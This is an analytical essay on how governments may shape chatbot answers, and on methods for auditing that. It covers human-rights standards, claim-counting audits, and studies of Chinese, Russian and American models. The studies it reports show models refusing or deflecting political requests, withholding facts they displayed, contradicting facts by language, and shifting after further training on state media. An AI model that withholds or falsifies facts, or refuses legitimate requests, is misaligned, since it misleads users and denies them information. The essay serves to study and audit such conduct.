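Under the UN's *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, every business should respect human rights, including those in the Covenant. The principles describe this responsibility as a "global standard of expected conduct". They are not law, and they keep this responsibility separate from legal liability.

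Under Principle 19, what a company should do depends on its part in the harm. A company that causes the harm should stop. One that contributes to it should end its contribution and use its influence to reduce any remaining harm. If the company is connected to the harm only through a business partner, it should use any influence it has over that partner, try to gain more if it has too little, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. Before leaving, it should weigh the harm that leaving might do.

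If a company trains its own consumer chatbot to refuse the limerick, it is carrying out the restriction itself. The case is harder if a company sells a general model to a ministry, which then adds a hidden instruction to praise the king. If the company knew about the plan and helped with the tuning, it contributed to the restriction. If it only supplied the model, it may just be connected to the restriction. The Oversight Board reads Principle 19 as requiring developers, at a minimum, to help such customers understand when government pressure has shaped an answer.

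Under Principle 23, companies should obey the law and respect human rights wherever they operate, and "seek ways to honour" those rights when local law conflicts with them. If the law makes full respect impossible, companies should go as far as circumstances allow and be able to show what they tried. The principle does not specify whether a company should ever break the law. BIICL, a research institute for international law in London, lists the possible responses as complying in a different way, challenging the law in court, delaying, "responsible non-compliance" and leaving the country.

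More detailed instructions come from the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a group of technology companies, investors, academics and civil society organizations that began work in 2008 with Google, Microsoft and Yahoo among its founders. Global Network Initiative's *The GNI Principles* commit member companies to minimize the effect of government demands that conflict with international standards. Under the Global Network Initiative's *Implementation Guidelines*, a company that receives such a demand should:

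- ask for it in writing, with its legal basis and the name of the responsible official;
- interpret the demand, and the government's jurisdiction, so as to restrict as little expression as possible;
- ask officials to clarify or change a demand that seems too broad, and in suitable cases challenge it in court;
- tell users when it has blocked something, why, and on whose authority.

Members of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) also promise not to enter voluntary agreements that limit users' expression in ways that conflict with the principles. Under that promise, a GNI member should not sign a contract for the reported UAE chatbot if the contract, rather than a law, required a consumer version to follow the monarchy's line. However, OpenAI officials described a version for the government's own use, and the GNI defines a user as someone using a publicly available service, so a chatbot reserved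 for officials seems to fall outside the promise. Article 19 is also less useful there, because a government has more say over the tools its staff use at work than over what citizens read at home.

Membership of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) is voluntary. Independent assessors review each member company every two years, but the GNI's board judges only whether the company is making good-faith efforts and improving over time. The GNI's *The Operation of the GNI Principles when Local Law Conflicts* concedes that even principled conduct may not change what governments do in difficult countries. Leaving such a country has drawbacks too. Google closed its censored Chinese search engine in 2010 and sent users to an uncensored one in Hong Kong, which China later blocked. Google no longer took part in the censorship, but most people in mainland China ended up using domestic search engines that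 censored their results.

### Objections to using this standard

Some of the states most likely to ask for restrictions have not ratified the Covenant. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Oman have not signed it, Singapore and Malaysia have not joined either, and China signed in 1998 but has not ratified. Article 19 therefore does not bind these states as treaty law, and a company would be wrong to accuse the UAE of breaching it.

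Under the United Nations principles, a company has its own human rights responsibility whether or not the state is willing to meet its obligations, so it should ask the same questions in Abu Dhabi as in Bangkok. The UAE could object that it never agreed to the standard, but it did ratify the Arab Charter on Human Rights, which also protects the right to seek, receive and impart information across borders. Its protection is weaker because it requires people to exercise the right in line with "the fundamental values of society", which gives governments more room to restrict it.

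The Covenant's wide adoption is only moderately good evidence that its standard is not just Western. The UN General Assembly adopted it in 1966 by 106 votes to none, and Thailand, Indonesia, Cambodia and Vietnam all chose to join. But governments rather than the public cast those votes, much of the drafting took place while large parts of Africa and Asia were still colonies, and a government can ratify a treaty that it has little intention of following. Better evidence is that Western governments have lost cases under these rules or similar ones, including Canada over restrictions on English signs and Spain over speech about its king. The test also leaves room for local differences. A state may restrict a joke if it can prove that the joke would start a riot, but it may not appeal to culture in place of that proof.

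Limiting what a language model may say can interfere with its users' free expression, even though the model is not a speaker with rights of its own. The declaration by the free expression monitors of the UN, OSCE, OAS and ACHPR affirms that artificial intelligence cannot claim human rights. But the right at stake in the limerick case is the student's right to seek and receive the poem, and later to publish it. Similarly, a state that bans a book interferes with the rights of its readers, even if the author is dead.

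A right to receive information does not oblige anyone to supply it, just as a newspaper need not print every poem its readers would enjoy. If a company decides for its own reasons that its chatbot will not write satire, a user has little claim under Article 19 and can try another chatbot. The claim is much stronger if the state ordered the refusal, because the same order can bind every other provider in the country.

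## When does a change of tone become the withholding or falsifying of facts?

A government can ask for a chatbot that sounds local without changing the facts. The chatbot can use honorifics, take examples from local history and break bad news gently. The fact test allows all of this as long as the localized answer makes the same factual claims as the answer users elsewhere get. OpenAI's promise to adapt tone but not substance is much the same standard.

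The test requires a reference answer. The global version of the chatbot is the obvious source, but someone has to check its claims first because it may be wrong, especially about a small country. If the local version differs because it corrects a mistake, localization has improved the answer. In *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human Rights Topics*, the Media and Journalism Research Center used reference answers from experts instead of a chatbot. It paired 15 countries with sensitive local topics and compared the chatbots' answers on each of the 30 pairs with a short expert baseline.

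### Counting the claims

Suppose a user asks about the bread protests in Ostrania. The country, the protests and both answers are invented. The reference answer makes ten claims.

| Claim in the reference answer | Localized answer |
|---|---|
| 1. In March 2021 the government doubled the price of bread | Kept |
| 2. People protested in the capital for six days | Kept |
| 3. Some protesters set fire to shops | Kept |
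| 4. On the fourth day, police fired live ammunition at the crowd | Dropped |
| 5. Eleven protesters died | Contradicted ("two protesters died") |
| 6. One police officer died | Kept |
| 7. The government blamed foreign agents | Kept |
| 8. A judge's inquiry found no foreign involvement | Dropped |
| 9. The interior minister had approved the use of live ammunition | Dropped |
| 10. The government cancelled the price rise a month later | Kept |

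The localized answer keeps six of the ten claims, drops three and contradicts one. All four of the dropped or contradicted claims embarrassed the government, which matters more than the score. An answer that dropped the arson, the officer's death and the length of the protests, and got the month wrong, would also score six out of ten, but nobody would suspect the government of ordering those changes. Auditors should therefore note who benefits from each change. They should also check anything the localized answer adds, since an invented claim can mislead as much as a missing one.

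A short answer has to leave something out. To check whether a chatbot omitted a claim only for brevity, an auditor can ask about it directly, for example, "Who approved the use of live ammunition?" If the chatbot names the minister who did, it probably left the claim out for brevity. A refusal or a change of subject suggests that it is withholding the claim. Auditors should also repeat each question, because answers vary between attempts and random mistakes shouldn't always favor the government.

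The score also depends on how the auditor divides the text. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), which examines what Chinese models reveal or withhold, gives an AI system rules for this step. Each extracted fact must express exactly one claim and make sense on its own. One sample fact is that the Chinese government *claimed* to have maintained stability in Beijing in June 1989. That fact can be true even if the government's claim was false. Similarly, if the localized answer shortened claim 7 from "the government blamed foreign agents", which is true, to "foreign agents organised the protests", an auditor should not count the claim as kept.

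### Emphasis, order and loaded words

A localized answer could keep all ten claims, and so score ten out of ten, but still mislead readers about who was to blame. For example, it could open with the burnt shops and the dead officer, call the protesters "rioters", describe the shooting as "restoring order" and mention the minister only in the last line.

Real chatbots differ in this way too. On 21 July 2026, Russia Matters, a Harvard-based project, put nine questions about the war in Ukraine to chatbots from five countries for *How Biased Are Chatbots on Ukraine War?* (2026). When asked what year the war began, the American, Russian, Chinese and French chatbots answered 2022 and added that the conflict went back to 2014. Ukraine's Lapathoniia answered 2014, when Russia seized Crimea, and added that the full-scale phase began in 2022. All five gave both dates, so counting their claims would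 barely distinguish them, but Lapathoniia's order matches Ukraine's official position on when Russia started the war.

Matched prompts can help auditors detect loaded words. An auditor could ask the same chatbot about a similar shooting in a neighbouring country. If the chatbot says police "restored order" in Ostrania but "fired on a crowd" next door, it describes the same kind of act more kindly when the Ostranian government is responsible.

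### Refusals and falsehoods in Chinese models

The best evidence of facts being omitted on a large scale comes from China. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. Four were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five were American (two versions of Meta's Llama 2 and three of OpenAI's GPT models). The questions came from events that China had censored on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports and from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. Pan and Xu ran the tests in 2023 and 2025, generally asking each model every question in 100 separate conversations.

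When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models' answers also tended to be shorter, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

To measure falsehood, they counted "completely inaccurate" answers, meaning those that failed to convey the key parts of the correct answer. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to state that she is a journalist and that the authorities had arrested her. The rate ran from about 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM to about 22% for DeepSeek, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. The ranges overlap, so the evidence of falsehood is weaker than the evidence of refusal. BaiChuan's low rate may understate its tendency to give false answers, because a model that refuses most questions has probably avoided the ones it would have got wrong. The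 measure is also lenient. The localized answer about Ostrania might well pass, since it conveys that there were protests over bread and that people died.

Pan and Xu found three patterns among the completely inaccurate answers:

- *Refutation* challenges the question. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one, and that everyone should obey the law.
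- *Avoidance* omits the key information. A question about internet censorship produced an answer about managing the internet "in accordance with the law", with no mention of the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites.
- *Fabrication* substitutes something false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

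The fabricated answer may not be deliberate. A censor trying to discredit Liu would be unlikely to call him a Japanese weapons scientist. The answer looks more like an error by a model trained on little text about him, and Pan and Xu acknowledge that gaps in training data can produce false answers. But censorship may have caused the gap, because China has spent years removing such material from its internet.

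### Did regulation cause the difference?

Chinese models could differ from American ones for reasons other than China's rules on AI. They learn from different text and serve different customers, and their developers may have less money or computing power. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* makes the general point that a model's region affects its training data, languages and moderation together, so the causes are hard to separate.

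Pan and Xu tried to separate them in two ways. They first compared how often each model refused in Chinese and in English. If Chinese training text explained the refusals, a model should refuse much more often in Chinese. All the models did refuse more often in Chinese, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models.

They then looked at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, still covers. The gap between Chinese and American models was considerably smaller on these questions. If weak technology or customer preferences explained the refusals, Chinese models should have done badly here too. The result is strong evidence against weak technology and fairly strong evidence against customer preferences, although Chinese customers could still want caution on sensitive subjects in particular. It is weaker evidence against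 gaps in training data, because a Chinese model has probably read about the subjects Baidu covers, so a model that was merely ignorant would also do better on these questions. The better argument against ignorance is that a model with gaps in its knowledge tends to guess, as with Liu Xiaobo, whereas BaiChuan mostly refused.

The tested version of ChatGLM came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, and it refused far less often than the Chinese models released later. The rules may explain the difference, but ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its openness.

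None of this proves that state pressure caused the difference, as Pan and Xu acknowledge. They compared products from companies that differ in many ways besides the law they operate under. Stronger evidence would come from comparing the same model with and without the regulation, or from a company's internal instructions. The paper does cite something close to such instructions. After a campaign in 2025, China's internet regulator reported that companies including 360 had become better at blocking politically sensitive content. Together with the refusal rates, this report makes state pressure by far the most likely main cause, though nobody can say how much of the difference it explains.

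### Leaving out what the model knows

When a model's answer omits a fact, the model may lack the information or may be withholding it. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) tried to distinguish the two in DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They asked the model in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times, an archive of material censored in China, and compared its reasoning with its final answer on each topic.

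DeepSeek blocked only 12 topics outright, returning an error message or a blank reply. For another 72, about 11%, its reasoning contained keywords from the prompt but its final answer contained none. In these cases it had usually changed the subject, and most of the prompts involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. None of the 20 harmless comparison topics produced either result.

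The audit is better evidence of deflection than of hidden knowledge. The keywords came from the prompt, so finding them in the reasoning shows only that the model had identified the topic, not that it had the facts. The comparison group was also so small, at 20, that it would contain no cases about one time in ten even if deflection were equally common on harmless topics. The comparison prompts also left out the words "in China", so they differed from the others in more than the topic. However, a broader measure, the share of keywords that carried over into the answer, differed between the two groups by a statistically significant amount.

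The researchers also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. Words such as "transparency", "policy" and "government" often appeared in V3's reply but not in R1's. This could be a sign that R1 withheld material, but "comment", "objective" and "dimension" showed the same pattern, and they sound like words from a review. V3 may have been assessing R1's reasoning instead of answering the original question.

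A clearer example is Alice, a chatbot made by the Russian company Yandex. Policy Genome, a project that audits chatbots, asked it in English whether the Bucha massacre, in which Russian forces killed Ukrainian civilians, was staged. According to Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *Russia's war in Ukraine*, Alice first gave a factually correct answer, then replaced it with a statement that it could not respond. A lack of information can't explain the replacement, since Alice had already displayed the correct answer. When the project's founder, Samokhodskyi, asked in Russian, Alice falsely answered that the massacre was staged. This is a single case, but it shows a service withholding a fact in English and contradicting it in Russian.

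### State media as training data

A government can also influence a chatbot through its training data, without giving the developer any order. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, contains more than 3.1 million Chinese-language documents that matched news scripted by the state or articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party study app. These made up 1.64% of the collection's Chinese documents, but up to 24% of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions. Commercial models could also complete distinctive phrases from state media, which suggests that they had trained on similar text.

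To test whether state media in training data changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 further on state media documents. After training on as few as 6,400 of them, nearly 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's. The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly those with similar writing systems. This slightly weakens Pan and Xu's comparison of languages, because Chinese training text could also affect a model's answers in English.

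The team then had human raters compare GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. The raters, who did not know the purpose of the comparison, judged the Chinese version more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. Across 37 countries, commercial models gave more pro-government answers in the local language where the press was less free. The cross-country finding is only a correlation, but the training experiment shows that the proposed mechanism can work. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three models' assessments of the war in Ukraine also changed with the language of the question.

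Two of Waight and colleagues' results make it unlikely that the models have only absorbed a culture in which Chinese speakers write more warmly about their government. Raters saw no meaningful difference between the Chinese and English answers on prompts that were not about China, so Chinese is not just a more complimentary language. In the training experiment, scripted news had a larger effect than other state media, which had a larger effect than general Chinese web text. If the models were picking up the outlook of ordinary Chinese speakers, ordinary Chinese text should have had at least as large an effect as the government's scripts.

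The cause may also be a lack of credible information, rather than culture or censorship. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a small study of chatbots that cited Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, found little evidence that Russia had manipulated the models and attributed some of the citations to such gaps, or "data voids". Any small language can have these gaps without censorship. In China, however, the state helped to create the gap by removing independent reporting and then filled it with its own.

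"Censorship at one remove" is therefore the best description of the Chinese case. The state censored newspapers and websites, and models pass on some of the effect, including to Chinese speakers abroad. An American developer that trains on the resulting text is not itself a censor, since nobody ordered it to do anything. Princeton's school of public affairs quotes the team's worry that a model can "launder" state text into apparently neutral information (Princeton SPIA, 2026). A developer that knows this can add text from Taiwan, Hong Kong's exiled press and other independent Chinese-language sources, and check its model's answers across languages. That check needs to cover how favourable the answers are, which the researchers measured, because counting claims could miss an answer that is more flattering but contains no false statement.

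### Crimea, Taiwan and Kosovo

The wording used to describe a disputed territory can itself be part of the dispute. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of 118 million state media articles, includes Russian reports that Crimea "rejoined Russia" and Ukrainian reports that Russia "annexed" it. "Rejoined" suggests a voluntary return to a rightful home, while "annexed" suggests that Russia took the peninsula. An auditor who treats either verb as the reference therefore takes a side.

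An answer can avoid this problem by describing the events behind each verb. Russian troops took control of Crimea in early 2014. The authorities there held a referendum while the troops were present, and Russia then declared the peninsula part of its territory. The UN General Assembly declared the referendum invalid by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions. A reader who has those facts can judge either verb. An answer stating only that Crimea rejoined Russia after a referendum leaves out the troops and the UN vote, and would fail the test even with a milder verb.

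Taiwan has its own elected president, government and army, but China claims it and few countries formally recognise it. Zhang (2025), in *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts*, asked five chatbots whether Taiwan has a president. ChatGPT named Lai Ching-te and explained that Taiwan is independent in practice but lacks formal recognition. Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, described Taiwan as a province and corrected "Taiwan president" to "local administrative head". China's government can reasonably ask a chatbot to mention its claim to the island. But the question was whether an office exists, and Doubao answered as though Beijing's legal position settled the question.

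The words "de facto" often help because they let a writer state who governs without saying who should. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) includes "Taiwan is a de facto independent nation" in a set of 50 claims that are critical of China but factually grounded. The set is meant to test whether a model filters out falsehoods or merely sensitive subjects. Ten of the 19 models tested handled these claims much like any other political topic.

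Comparing a model's answers in two languages is not enough to detect withheld or falsified facts. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) scored 17 models on Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English. Only GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 got perfect scores in both languages. Qwen3 Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored zero out of ten in both, so an auditor who checked only whether its two scores agreed would have found nothing wrong.

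Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008. Many states recognise it, but Serbia does not. In 2025 a team from the Kosovo organisation Action for Democratic Society and its fact-checking site Hibrid.info gave ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Alice 100 standard prompts about Kosovo, the western Balkans and comparable disputes such as Crimea and Cyprus. *When chatbots become 'answer engines'* (Mehmeti, 2026), written by the team's leader, reports that most answers were broadly accurate, and that ChatGPT and DeepSeek did best. Alice refused most often and was the least accurate on sensitive subjects.

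The team also measured how similar the answers were in meaning. ChatGPT and DeepSeek often produced very similar text about Kosovo, while Alice differed more. Similarity scores can help identify answers that need a closer look, but they cannot show which answer is right. An automatic measure may rate "Kosovo is an independent state" and "Kosovo is not an independent state" as close because they share nearly every word.

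In a second test, the team asked the chatbots three sensitive questions in English from six Balkan countries. ChatGPT and DeepSeek answered fairly consistently across countries, but Alice answered in Russian in some and refused in others. With only three questions, some of these differences could be ordinary variation between attempts, and Mehmeti does not claim to have shown coordination between developers and governments. The test is worth repeating on a larger scale, because a chatbot that gives one account of Kosovo in Serbia and another in a neighboring country would fail the fact test in at least one of them.

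### If no framing is neutral

One objection to all of this is that no neutral answer exists to serve as a reference. Someone has to choose the ten claims, and historians in Belgrade and Pristina would choose different ones about Kosovo. Using models from uninvolved countries doesn't solve the problem. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) found that such models generally tended towards neutrality but favoured Japan over the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. Zhang found that Western chatbots were sometimes negative about China, but when asked why China refuses to recognise Taiwan's independence, they explained China's position and left out Taiwan's.

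A neutral tone can also mislead. Nilsson-Julien reports that the Policy Genome study found Western chatbots generally reliable but sometimes prone to "false balance". When asked who provoked the conflict in Ukraine, Grok called the question highly contentious and said the answer depended on one's perspective. The researchers thought this lent legitimacy to Russia's account. Others might reply that "provoked" is a loaded word and that Grok was right to question it, and facts alone can't settle that disagreement.

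The objection is right about framing, but the fact test requires only that claims be true, not that their framing be neutral. A claim can stay true when its framing changes. For example, eleven people died in Ostrania whether the speaker calls them martyrs or rioters. Auditors can also make the choice of claims fairer by letting each side of a dispute add the facts it considers essential and keeping those that prove true. This makes the list longer, but neither side can remove the other's facts.

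This still allows plenty of localization. A chatbot for Serbia could use Serbia's official name for the territory, Kosovo and Metohija, and begin with Serbia's objections to independence, so long as it also reported that Kosovo has its own elected government and that many states recognise it. Serbia and Kosovo reached a similar compromise in 2012, agreeing that Kosovo's name would carry an asterisk at regional meetings, with a footnote describing the name as "without prejudice to positions on status".

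Localization is harder to tell apart from censorship when every fact survives and only the emphasis changes. Auditors have no agreed way to measure balance, and a local audience may have good reasons to want its own side of a dispute first. Before calling such a change censorship, an auditor would need other evidence, such as an order from a ministry or chatbot answers that excuse one government for conduct they condemn in others.

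## Does it matter whether a rule bans a topic or a viewpoint?

When a chatbot declines to answer, an auditor has no claims to count but can still look at which requests it declines. Suppose a chatbot in Ostrania will not write poems about any politician. This is a topic restriction, which bars a subject regardless of the opinion expressed. If the chatbot will write an ode to the president but not a satire, it is following a viewpoint restriction, which bars one opinion on a subject and allows others. The chatbot that writes only odes looks much more like a tool of political censorship. American courts have worked out the reasons in more detail than anyone else, and their cases also show where the distinction fails.

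### The distinction in American law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. A law that restricts speech because of its subject is presumptively unconstitutional, and the Supreme Court treats a law that restricts one opinion as worse still. Five of its cases show how the distinction works:

- In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), teenagers had allegedly burned a cross in a Black family's yard. The city charged one of them under an ordinance that covered "fighting words", meaning insults likely to start a fight, only if they concerned race, colour, creed, religion or gender. The Court struck it down because it singled out certain subjects and, in practice, one side's opinions.
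- In *Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995), the university paid to print student magazines but refused to pay for a Christian one. The Court ruled that this discriminated against a viewpoint.
- In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), an Arizona town put tighter limits on signs giving directions to church services than on political signs. The Court struck down the rules because they depended on what a sign said, even though the town had shown no hostility to the church.
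- In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the trademark office refused to register the name of an Asian American band, the Slants, under a ban on disparaging trademarks. The Court struck down the ban as viewpoint discrimination.
- In *Vidal v. Elster* (2024), a man wanted to register "Trump too small" as a trademark for shirts. The Court upheld a rule against registering a living person's name without consent, partly because the rule applies to flattering and critical trademarks alike.

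The Court returned to the distinction in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Colorado barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to offer acceptance and support. The Court held, eight to one, that the law discriminated by viewpoint when Colorado applied it to a counsellor who only talks with her clients.

Justice Elena Kagan's separate opinion, available in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Kagan's Arguments for "Relax[ing] Our Guard"* (2026), gives two reasons why viewpoint rules are especially bad. They skew the debate a society relies on to find the truth. They also suggest a bad motive, because a government that silences one opinion and leaves its opposite alone is probably hostile to the opinion it silences. Kagan also imagined a reversed law that let counsellors discourage a gay identity but not affirm it, and noted that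 the Constitution would apply in the same way. Someone who sees no harm in banning a chatbot from mocking the president can use the same test and ask whether a ban on praising the president would be acceptable.

A viewpoint rule is not always political censorship. Colorado said it was protecting teenagers from a practice associated with depression and suicide attempts, and its law did not shield any official from criticism. In dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson accepted that the law discriminated by viewpoint but would have upheld it as a regulation of medical care. Bans on Holocaust denial are viewpoint rules too. An auditor who finds a viewpoint restriction still has to ask whom it protects.

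The First Amendment binds only governments in the United States, so it doesn't constrain the UAE or OpenAI, which could lawfully train ChatGPT to reject every socialist opinion. Many other democracies give less weight to the distinction between banning a topic and banning a viewpoint. But Kagan's reasons for the distinction do not depend on the American constitution. A one-sided ban skews debate as much in the UAE as in the United States, and it is evidence of the same kind of motive in both countries.

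It can be hard to tell whether a rule bans a topic or a viewpoint. In *Rosenberger*, the university considered its rule a topic restriction because the rule denied funding to any religious advocacy, including advocacy of atheism. Four justices agreed. The majority replied that other magazines could discuss the same questions from a secular perspective, and that excluding several opinions can distort a debate as much as excluding one. The answer depended on how broadly each side defined the subject. A government could exploit this ambiguity by describing a ban on criticising the army as a topic restriction on "attacks on the armed forces". An auditor should therefore define the subject broadly enough to include both praise and criticism, which in this case means treating the army itself as the subject.

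### Changing one thing at a time

A developer might not publish its chatbot's rules, so auditors have to infer them from matched prompts. An auditor could ask the Ostranian chatbot for a poem mocking Ostrania's president over the price of bread, then repeat the request twice, once changing only the country and once changing only "mocking" to "praising". If the chatbot refuses the original request, its responses to the other two suggest what kind of rule it is following.

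| Mocking a foreign president | Praising Ostrania's president | Likely rule |
|---|---|---|
| Writes it | Writes it | A viewpoint restriction that protects Ostrania's president |
| Writes it | Refuses | A topic restriction that covers only Ostrania's president |
| Refuses | Writes it | A general rule against mocking leaders |
| Refuses | Refuses | A topic restriction that covers all leaders |

A general rule against mockery might be a matter of manners. To find out, the auditor can ask the chatbot for a serious essay criticising the president's bread policy. If it writes one, the rule restricts tone but still allows the criticism.

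Swapping the country in a request also changes the law and the danger to the user. Organising a march without police permission is riskier in Beijing than in Toronto, so a chatbot could treat the two requests differently out of concern for the user.

### What happened when researchers made the swaps

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with 216 political requests on 18 topics, including the minimum wage, election procedures and rules for the press. They varied the place, the viewpoint, and whether the user wanted to express an opinion alone or organise other people. In one request, an ordinary citizen asks for help organising a peaceful, lawful strike in Guangzhou and Wuhan to express opposition to the Chinese government's minimum-wage policy. Other versions move the strike to Lyon and Marseille or to the invented towns of Riverton and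 Oakvale, change "opposition" to "support", or replace the strike with a brief that the citizen wants help to research and write alone.

Four of the models were Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four were American (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). The other two were small models with downloadable weights, one from each country. The table gives the percentage of English requests that each group refused.

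| Models | About China | About a foreign democracy | About an invented place | Organising others | Expressing an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 59.7 | 32.6 |
| American | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 15.0 | 0.5 |
| Small, downloadable | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 48.6 | 5.6 |

The Chinese models were far more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign democracy. They treated foreign and invented places much alike, so mentioning a place does not by itself explain the gap. Kimi supplied a practical plan for organising a petition in Canadian cities, but when the cities were Chinese, it refused and pointed the user to official channels. Three of the four Chinese models were usually willing to help people campaign in foreign democracies, refusing only 11% to 13% of those requests, but Doubao refused 61.1%.

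The American models were also more cautious about China, which suggests that concern for the user may explain part of the pattern. China requires police permission for demonstrations, so a march that a model helps to plan there might not be lawful. But this explanation works less well for opinions. Publishing criticism in China can be dangerous too, yet the American models almost never refused to help someone write an opinion. The Chinese models refused 41.7% of requests to express opposition to a government, even when averaged over all three kinds of place.

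Mistaking criticism for organising does not explain the Chinese models' refusals. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled 95.2% of the critical opinions as involving no mobilisation. Doubao declined to classify most of the requests about organising in China.

### Support for the government did not guarantee help

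Changing support to opposition raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 15.0 percentage points, while changing an opinion into a request to organise people raised it by 27.1 points.

| Chinese models' refusals (%) | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing an opinion | 23.6 | 41.7 |
| Organising others | 53.7 | 65.7 |

The Chinese models therefore refused to help organise support for a government more often than they refused to help write criticism of one. These percentages combine requests about China with requests about other places, but the models must have refused at least 44% of the requests to organise support for China's government. Their 86.1% refusal rate for China is an average over four equally large groups of requests, so the rate for this group would be about 44% even if they had refused everything in the other three.

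The evidence on organising is less secure than the evidence on China. Doubao refused requests for help with political organising more often than requests for opinions, by 49 points. The gap was 42 points for Qwen and 19 for Kimi, while DeepSeek refused both about equally often. Liu and colleagues also tested whether the models refused organising of any kind by asking for help with book drives, blood donations and other charitable events. Organising raised refusals by only about 8 points in these cases. But there were just 12 such requests, and the difference from political organising was statistically significant under some methods of calculation but not others. Some of the political requests were also odd. Few people go on strike to support a government's policy, so a model might reasonably treat such a request as suspicious.

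The American models treated the two sides more unequally when users wanted to organise. The study's regression results imply that they refused about 22% of requests to organise against a government and about 8% of requests to organise in support of one. Nearly all of their refusals concerned China, so they must have refused about two-thirds of the requests to organise against China's government and about a quarter of those to organise in support of it. This gap resembles a viewpoint restriction protecting the Chinese Communist Party, but caution about users' safety could also produce it, since opposing the government there is more dangerous than supporting it. Nothing in the study suggests that China's government pressured the American developers. Matched prompts can show that a model treats two opinions differently, but other evidence is needed to establish why.

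### Why the language and the comparison matter

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese with the Chinese models. Organising mattered about as much as before, but the gap in refusals between requests about China and requests about foreign democracies shrank from 62 points to about 18. Part of the reason is that the models deflected more often in Chinese. They sent users to official channels or gave heavily hedged, partial help in 23% of their political answers, compared with 2% in English. Counting those answers as failures to help widens the gap in Chinese to about 32 points. An auditor would have missed most of the deflection by testing only in English, and would have overestimated how helpful the models were in Chinese by counting only refusals.

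A simpler comparison of refusal rates was much less informative. Liu and colleagues gave the Chinese and American models 58 political requests and 58 non-political ones of similar severity. The gap between the two countries' models was 18.4 points larger on the political requests, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.243), since about a quarter of the ways to split the eight models into two groups of four produce a difference at least that large. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini, the two most permissive American models, made the difference disappear.

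The political requests in that comparison also came from would-be oppressors, who wanted help with tasks such as manipulating elections, censoring the press or staging a coup. A model that refuses to plan a coup is not censoring its users in any relevant sense. Pan and Xu found their much larger gap on questions about Chinese politics, so the two results do not conflict.

### Why censors target organising

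Long before chatbots, China's human censors objected even when people organised in the government's favour, as King, Pan and Roberts (2013) found in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*. The researchers downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites during the first half of 2011, before the censors could reach them, and later checked which had disappeared.

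"How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression" compares two theories of what censors want to remove. One is that they target criticism of the state. The other is that they target discussion of events that could bring people together outside the government's control, whether or not the posts are critical. Censors removed about 80% of posts about three such events, including the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei and protests in Inner Mongolia, whether the posts criticised the state or supported it. They removed only about 10% of posts on three sensitive policy subjects with no such event, including the one-child policy, again regardless of which side the writer took.

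Censors left up a post that accused a city government of being "shameless with greed" and another that called the one-child policy brutal. But they removed a post about a man who had set off bombs in a dispute over housing demolition, although its author condemned him and praised the government's housing measures. They also removed rumours that salt protects against radiation, which had nothing to do with the state but had led to a rush to the shops.

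A ruling party has reasons to tolerate criticism. Its leaders learn from complaints which policies people hate and which local officials are corrupt. King and colleagues argue that leaders can survive looking bad as long as people do not act together. Joining a protest is dangerous for anyone who expects to be alone, so news that others are gathering can draw more people out than another argument against the government. Even a crowd that supports the government shows people that they can gather without official permission, and the same crowd may want something else next time.

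Banning the whole topic is also easier. Censors would struggle to agree on whether a particular post might start a protest, but they can quickly see whether it is about one. King and colleagues concluded that censors therefore judge a post by its subject, whatever opinion it expresses.

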